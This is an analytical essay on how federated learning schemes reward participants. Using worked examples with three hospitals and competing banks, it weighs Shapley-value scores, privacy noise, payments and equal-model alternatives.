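The second score, Everybody-Else, uses only the other participants' reports. Each participant j reports how far the joint model exceeds its standalone model and how good a model the others would have without it. The server divides these amounts among the others, so before rescaling participant i gets

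$$\frac{1}{2(n-1)^2}\sum_{j\neq i}\big[v(N)-v(\{j\})+v(N\setminus\{j\})\big]$$

For the hospitals, this gives A and B 14.25 each and C 13.5. The ranking is right, but the gap between A and C shrinks from 3 points to 0.75. With n participants, the gaps before rescaling are (n − 1)² times smaller than Fair-Private's. For nine participants that is a factor of 64, so the power rule at ρ = 1 would give everyone almost the same model. A participant that adds nothing can also score well. In one of Jaramillo Velez and colleagues' examples, three participants with Shapley values of 0, 1 and 2 get Everybody-Else scores of 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

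In tests with nine participants on three sets of medical images and CIFAR-10, both scores had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.98 with Shapley values from retraining, compared with 0.48 to 0.75 for leave-one-out. This is strong evidence that the scores rank participants well, but weaker evidence about the sizes of the gaps between participants, which determine model rewards. When Jaramillo Velez and colleagues compared sizes, they first subtracted the lowest score from all the others, which hides the shrinkage.

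Everybody-Else also lets participants cheat by lowering their rivals' scores. If C claims that A and B would make a 24-point model without it instead of a 30-point one, A's and B's scores each fall to 13.5 and tie with C's, so C receives the joint model. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest looking for unusual reports or replacing the average with a median. They exclude false identities and collusion from their analysis.

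These scores are also hard to combine with unequal rewards during training. A participant needs the joint model to subtract its own update from it, so the server would have to send everyone the best model in every round. The method of Wu and colleagues needs the sums of many overlapping subsets of updates, and subtracting one sum from another can reveal an individual update. Choosing a network's width after training is easier to combine with secure aggregation, provided participants can't copy the full network in the meantime.

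### Privacy that costs accuracy

Participants can also protect their records by adding noise before they share anything. Differential privacy guarantees that what a hospital shares looks nearly the same whether or not any one patient's record is included. A stronger guarantee requires more noise. In the 2024 scheme of Sim and colleagues, each participant chooses its own guarantee. Adding more noise to its summary lowers the participant's expected worth, so it should receive a worse model. Sim and colleagues intend this to deter excessive privacy, because one participant's noise makes the joint model worse for everyone.

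In the earlier example of information gain, a hospital's three readings were worth 0.69. If two such hospitals train together, their joint data are worth 0.97, so each has a Shapley value of 0.49 and gets the joint model. Suppose the first hospital adds enough noise to its average reading to make its data only as informative as a single reading, which is worth 0.35. The joint data are then worth 0.80, and the Shapley values are 0.23 for the first hospital and 0.58 for the second. At ρ = 1, the first hospital's reward falls from 0.97 to 0.32.

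Lowering ρ to about 0.91 raises this reward to 0.35, which satisfies individual rationality as Sim and colleagues define it here. They compare the reward with a model trained on the participant's noisy summary, because the server can't see the exact data. But the hospital could use its exact records to train a model worth 0.69, about twice its reward, and the reward would match that only if ρ were about 0.16 or less. The hospital could still gain by combining the model it receives with its exact records, but this form of individual rationality doesn't guarantee it a better model than it could train alone.

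The scheme also relies on participants to report truthfully how many records they have and how much noise they added. Sim and colleagues suggest legal contracts and trusted data-sharing platforms to enforce this.

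## Whether better contributors should get better models

Even a scheme that measured contributions perfectly and resisted every form of cheating would give some participants a worse model than the server could give them. The case for doing this has three premises:

1. Participants who contribute more deserve a greater return.
2. The Shapley value measures how much each participant contributes.
3. The return should take the form of a better model.

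If all three premises are true, the quality of a participant's model should rise with the participant's Shapley value. The third premise is the most doubtful, but the first two also have problems.

### What the hospitals give and take

If all three hospitals receive the joint model, A still improves from 24 points to 42. A loses no accuracy when C gets the same model, so A doesn't obviously have a complaint. In *Trade-off between Payoff and Model Rewards in Shapley-Fair Collaborative Machine Learning*, Nguyen, Low and Jaillet (2022) argue that a party that contributes more will feel "under-rewarded" if everyone gets the same model and nothing else makes up the difference.

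Their analysis makes this complaint more precise. Suppose C is already in the project and the other two join in random order. A adds 24 points to C's model if it joins before B and 6 if it joins after, an average of 15. Repeating this calculation for every pair shows how much each hospital gives to the others and gains from them.

| Hospital | Gives to the others | Gains from the others | Difference |
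|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 15 = 21 | 18 | +3 |
| B | 6 + 15 = 21 | 18 | +3 |
| C | 12 + 12 = 24 | 30 | −6 |

C takes more than it gives, so it is reasonable to say that it owes the others something. But C also gives the most, and it has the lowest Shapley value only because that value includes each hospital's standalone value. A gives the others 21 points and has a standalone value of 24, which add up to 45, three times its Shapley value. C gives 24 points and has a standalone value of 12, for a total of 36.

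This is a strong objection to the second premise, because if a participant deserves a reward for what it does for others, C should rank first. A defender can reply that the Shapley value measures contributions to the joint model, and that A's use of this model counts as much as anyone else's. That is a sensible way to measure contributions, but nobody owes A a reward for the part that benefits only A.

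The second premise also depends on the participants agreeing on what counts as quality, and Pejo concludes that no single metric is adequate for rewarding participants equitably. Giving everyone the same model requires no measure of contribution.

### A weaker copy saves nothing

When rewards are proportional to Shapley values (ρ = 1), C's model diagnoses 83.6% of patients correctly instead of 92%. If C sees 1,000 patients a year, 84 more of them get a wrong diagnosis, and no patient at A or B is better off.

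Parfit (1991) discusses a similar problem in *Equality or priority*. If inequality is bad in itself, then a world in which everyone is equally badly off is in one respect better than a world in which some people are better off. Most people find this unacceptable, which is the basis of what Parfit calls the levelling down objection. The server lowers C's model to create inequality, not to remove it, but we can still ask how an outcome that is worse for someone and better for nobody could be an improvement.

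Some philosophers think this kind of objection proves less than it seems to. *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* argues that egalitarians can resist it. In *Reflections on Equality, Value and Paradox*, Smilansky (2015) points out that we often make some people worse off without benefiting anyone, and that moral practice requires this, though he thinks the objection keeps its force against egalitarianism. For example, an examiner who fails a student for cheating may benefit nobody. But the student did something wrong, while C only contributed less, so supporters of unequal models still need to explain who gains from them.

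### Excludable public goods

Economists call something like a shared model an excludable public good. One person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, but the provider can keep people out. *On the optimality of Shapley mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (2023) describes the simplest case, in which the good costs the same however many people use it, and the group has to decide whether to pay for it and who may use it.

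Excluding someone from a good that already exists saves nothing, but being able to exclude people can help fund the good. *Serial Cost-Sharing of Excludable Public Goods* (Moulin, 1994) compares two rules. Without exclusion, everyone says how much they want, the group produces the lowest amount requested, and all share the cost equally. With exclusion, those who want more can pay for it among themselves, and the person who wanted least neither pays for the extra nor uses it. When each extra unit costs more than the last, nobody can gain by misreporting under either rule, and everyone prefers the rule with exclusion.

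Suppose the hospitals want to buy labelled scans. A basic set costs 30 and an extension costs another 40. The basic set is worth 25 each to A and B and 12 to C, and the extension is worth a further 25 each to A and B but only 5 to C. Split three ways, the basic set costs 10 each, which all three accept. The extension would cost 13.3 each, which C refuses, so the hospitals buy only the basic set unless they can exclude C from the extension. If they can, A and B pay 20 each for it, gain 5 each, and leave C no worse off.

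C could use the extension at no extra cost. But if the hospitals let C do so, A could also claim not to want the extension in the hope of using it free. B wouldn't then pay the 40 alone for something worth 25 to it.

Dearden's *Serial cost sharing of excludable public goods* (1998) shows that this rule is also free of envy under fairly general conditions, meaning that nobody would swap their own amount and payment for someone else's. C could have had the extension for 20 but preferred not to. A small hospital in a federation has no such choice, because it can't contribute records it doesn't have. Moulin's argument therefore supports giving worse models to participants who hold back data, but gives much less support for doing so to those who share everything they have.

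Gravel and Poitevin (2019), in *Optimal provision of a public good with costly exclusion*, study a case closer to the small hospital's, in which people have the same preferences but different capacities to contribute. They find that when the authority is imperfectly informed, the best arrangement often gives people different amounts of the good. This is plausibly because people with a high capacity would otherwise pretend to have a low one. That reason largely disappears if a server can verify how much data each hospital has.

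### Whether unequal models bring in more data

The main defence against the waste objection is that unequal rewards attract participants who would otherwise withhold their data, so even the weakest participant ends up with a better model. Whether this is true for C depends on ρ and on who would leave if everyone received the same model. If only A would leave, B and C could still make a 36-point model. At ρ = 1, C gets only 33.6 points with A in the project, so it would do better without A. It gains from keeping A only if ρ is below about 0.69. If both A and B would leave, C would have only its own 12-point model, so even the proportional rule would leave it better off.

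It is also unclear why A would leave, since it gets the 42-point model under either arrangement. Unequal rewards can motivate A only if it would get a worse model for contributing less, or if it wants C's model to be worse than its own. Accuracy shaping uses the threat of a worse model, but in equilibrium everyone still receives the best one.

A server can also try to keep participants by improving the common model. In *Federated Learning by Utility-Constrained Stochastic Aggregation for Improving Rational Participation*, Yashwanth, Singh and colleagues (2026) assume that a participant stays only if the shared model outperforms its own model on its test data. Each participant reports how its accuracy varies with the weight of its update, and the lowest accuracy it would accept. The server then chooses weights that satisfy as many participants as it can. According to the paper, this method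 improves retention and the shared model. But the method relies on honest reports and assumes that participants don't care how good their rivals' models are.

Participants with a lot of data are the most likely to leave. For a simple estimation problem, *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning* (2021) proves that if every participant has at most $\mu_e/\sigma^2$ records, no group would all prefer to leave the full coalition. $\mu_e$ measures the noise in the records, and $\sigma^2$ measures how much the right answer differs between participants. If $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, the limit is 1,000 records. Participants above the limit may still want to stay.

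Mukhtiar and colleagues say that treating all participants equally makes it harder to attract high-quality ones. The best test would be to invite similar hospitals to join federations on different terms, and to track which hospitals join, how many records they contribute and which ones stay. The defence of unequal treatment would succeed if the weakest hospitals received better models under unequal terms than similar hospitals did under equal terms.

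### Competitors who want to stay ahead

The waste objection assumes that A loses nothing when C's model improves. The standard analysis of excludable goods similarly assumes that each person's benefit depends only on what they receive. This is often false for competing firms.

In *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026) model a firm's profit as its market share multiplied by the chance that a customer who visits accepts its offer. Both rise with the quality of the firm's model. Suppose 80% of visitors accept a large bank's offer when it uses its own model, 60% accept a small bank's, and 90% would accept an offer based on a joint model. Customers divide between the banks in proportion to the squares of their acceptance rates.

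| Arrangement | Large bank's profit | Small bank's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 0.512 | 0.216 | 0.728 |
| Joint model for both | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| Equal gains | 0.576 | 0.243 | 0.819 |

The large bank would refuse to share if both banks received the joint model. Under the equal-gain contract, the large bank gets the joint model and the small bank gets one that wins 67.5% of visitors. Market shares stay the same and both banks' profits rise by 12.5%. Colin-Mourre and colleagues also prove that an arrangement cannot be changed to help one firm without hurting another if and only if at least one firm receives all the data. This condition is essentially weak efficiency, derived from profits.

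Here the large bank does gain from the small bank's weaker model, which makes this the best case for unequal rewards. But the small bank's customers get worse offers than they could. The contract also sets the quality of the model each firm receives by how good its own model was before sharing, so this example supports giving firms unequal models but not using the Shapley value to set their quality.

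How much firms lose by sharing depends on the market. In *Defection-Free Collaboration between Competitors in a Learning System* (2024), two firms that share fully end up with equally good models and no profit. In the model of Colin-Mourre and colleagues, full sharing gives the highest total profit. The results may differ because their model leaves out price competition, which is usually strongest between identical products.

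Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023), in *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, study firms whose models lower their costs. Their formula for two firms that compete by choosing how much to produce implies that a firm gains from sharing if

$$2 \times \text{its own cost saving} > \gamma \times \text{its rival's cost saving}$$

where γ is close to 1 when the products are nearly identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If sharing saves a large firm 3 per unit and its smaller rival 10, the large firm gains as long as γ is below 0.6. Firms with sufficiently different products therefore have reason to share even if everyone gets the same model. Evidence on how customers respond to differences in quality would help determine where unequal models are necessary.

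### Luck and need

Hospital C may have few records because it serves a small town or can't afford better scanners. Neither reason makes it less deserving of a good model. A weaker model would harm its patients, who had no say in what data the hospital could contribute.

C's patients also have the most to gain, because C's standalone model is right for only 62% of them, compared with 74% at A and B. Parfit's priority view holds that benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are. On this view, an extra point of accuracy matters more for C's patients than for A's, so C's model should be the last one the server makes worse.

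Sim and colleagues point out that collecting data is costly and that parties won't simply donate it. This is a good reason to reimburse A, but Shapley values don't measure costs. A federation could instead reward participants for the share of their records they contribute. C would then get the full model for sharing all its records, though the server would have to know how many records each hospital holds.

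### Fair at first, equal in the end

To counter the "rich get richer" effect, which can put off poorer participants, Lin and colleagues designed a method for long projects in which new data keep arriving. It has two phases. In the first, the participants share the latest model while the server estimates their Shapley values from their updates, until a statistical test indicates that the estimates have settled. Lin and colleagues argue that participants will accept equal treatment at this stage because the model isn't very good yet. The second phase took about five times as long in their experiments. In each round, the server makes several random draws, and only the participants it draws receive the latest model and send updates. Participant i's chance in each draw is

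$$\varrho_i=\frac{\exp(\psi_i/\lambda)}{\sum_j \exp(\psi_j/\lambda)}$$

where $\psi_i$ is its estimated contribution. A small λ strongly favors the best contributors, and a very large one gives everyone nearly the same chance.

If a participant receives the model with probability q in each round, its copy is on average (1 − q)/q rounds old, which is one round for q = 0.5 and nine rounds for q = 0.1. (Lin and colleagues give (1 − q)/q², which is too large but ranks participants in the same order.) A nine-round lag matters while the model is improving quickly but hardly matters near the end of training, so the weaker contributors catch up.

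They tested the method with 30 participants on five datasets, including images of colorectal tissue. When participants' inputs had different amounts of noise, the correlation between a participant's noise and its average loss ranged from 0.38 to 0.68, higher than for the cosine scheme on every dataset. When participants had wrong labels instead, the cosine scheme did much better on electricity data, with a correlation of 0.83 compared with 0.38 for their method.

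The accuracies below show how unequal the rewards were. They are averaged over all of training on handwritten digits, with participants who had different amounts of data.

| Method | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 39.2% | 64.6% |
| Federated averaging | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| Cosine scheme | 55.1% | 58.0% |
| Lin and colleagues | 64.3% | 65.4% |

The weakest participants did very well, gaining about 25 points of accuracy. The highest accuracy rose by only 0.8 points, which is within the margin of error, and the gap between the best and worst models was about one point. This method therefore gives little incentive to strong participants who would join only to get a clearly better model than others. Lin and colleagues say that the gains at the top confirm the value of including poorer participants. But they compared the top participants' results with training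 alone, and a fairer test would compare them with the results of a federation of only the stronger participants.

Raising λ makes the models even more equal. In the test with noisy digits, raising it from 1/150 to 1/10 lowered the correlation from 0.65 to 0.12. The standard deviation of participants' accuracies fell from 0.22 to 0.05 percentage points, so the differences were tiny at both settings.

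### Alternatives for the three hospitals

The table compares several arrangements for hospitals A, B and C. Each hospital values one unit of money as much as one point of accuracy.

| Arrangement | A and B each get | C gets |
|---|---|---|
| Same model for all | 42 | 42 |
| Same model with payments | 42, plus 3 in money | 42, and pays 6 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' rule, no money available | 42 | 36 |
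| Proportional Shapley rewards | 42 | 33.6 |

A different goal is to make the model equally accurate for every participant. Suppose the joint model is right for 95% of patients at A and B but 86% at C. q-FFL, which Mukhtiar and colleagues describe, gives more weight to participants with higher losses, and might produce a model that is right for about 91% of patients everywhere. The lost accuracy at A and B wouldn't be pure waste, because C's patients would get a more accurate model.

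Equality alone is a poor target, however, since the server could also achieve it by lowering everyone to 86%. In Lin and colleagues' experiments with noisy digits, q-FFL gave the most equal accuracies, but they averaged 10%, no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues blame noise in the data. But at the setting they used, q-FFL gives a participant with twice another's loss only about 7% more weight, so something else may have gone wrong in training.

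Core-based solutions resemble the stability condition for model rewards. *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability* (2022) calls a common model core-stable if no coalition could benefit significantly by training a model on only its members' data. The 42-point model is core-stable because no smaller coalition can train one worth more than 36. But if A and B have the joint model, no coalition would leave whether C gets a model worth 12 points, 42 or anything in between, so the core doesn't determine how good C's model should be. It is more useful when participants' data conflict and a common model works badly for some of them.

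*Egalitarian-Equivalent Cost Sharing of a Public Good* (Moulin, 1987) combines the core with a form of equality. Moulin's rule makes everyone as well off as if they had received the same amount of the good free, and sets that amount as high as the group can afford. If training costs 9 units in total, each hospital could pay 3 for the 42-point model and be as well off as with a free 39-point one. Moulin proves that his solution is in the core, but his participants contribute money, not data, and the rule would charge A and C the same.

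Payments can recognise contributions without making anyone's model worse. Nguyen and colleagues give everyone the joint model and set participant i's payment at

$$p_i = n\phi_i - v(N)$$

A positive number means that the participant receives money. This payment rule is provably the only one that is symmetric and linear, has payments that add up to zero, and charges a useless participant the full value of the model. Each hospital's payment is the difference between what it gives and what it takes, so A and B each receive 3 × 15 − 42 = 3, and C pays 6.

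After the payments, A and B each end up with 45 and C with 36. All three are better off than under proportional Shapley rewards, which give them 42, 42 and 33.6. If the hospitals can pay each other and agree on what accuracy is worth, the proportional scheme leaves everyone worse off than necessary.

A participant that can't pay receives a weaker model under Nguyen and colleagues' rule. With no money, C gets a 36-point model, and each unit it can spend raises that by one point, up to 42. In one of their experiments, giving one participant a budget also improved three others' models, because they spent the money it paid them on better models.

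Hu and colleagues combine model rewards with payments in a setting where participants share only their models' predictions. A host combines the predictions into labels for a public dataset, and participants use these labels to improve their own models. A participant's contribution, $\phi_i$, is the average weight of its predictions. Each participant receives labels in proportion to this weight and can buy more. If the weights add up to 1, a payment of $p_i$ buys an extra share of $p_i/(1-\phi_i)$ of the labels, and the other participants divide the money in proportion to their weights.

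Suppose three participants have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Scaling the weights so that the first participant gets all the labels gives them free shares of 100%, 60% and 40%. The third can buy the remaining 60% for 0.48, with 0.30 going to the first and 0.18 to the second. This avoids waste when a weak contributor has money. But a small hospital with no budget would still get only 40% of the labels, although the rest would cost nothing to copy.
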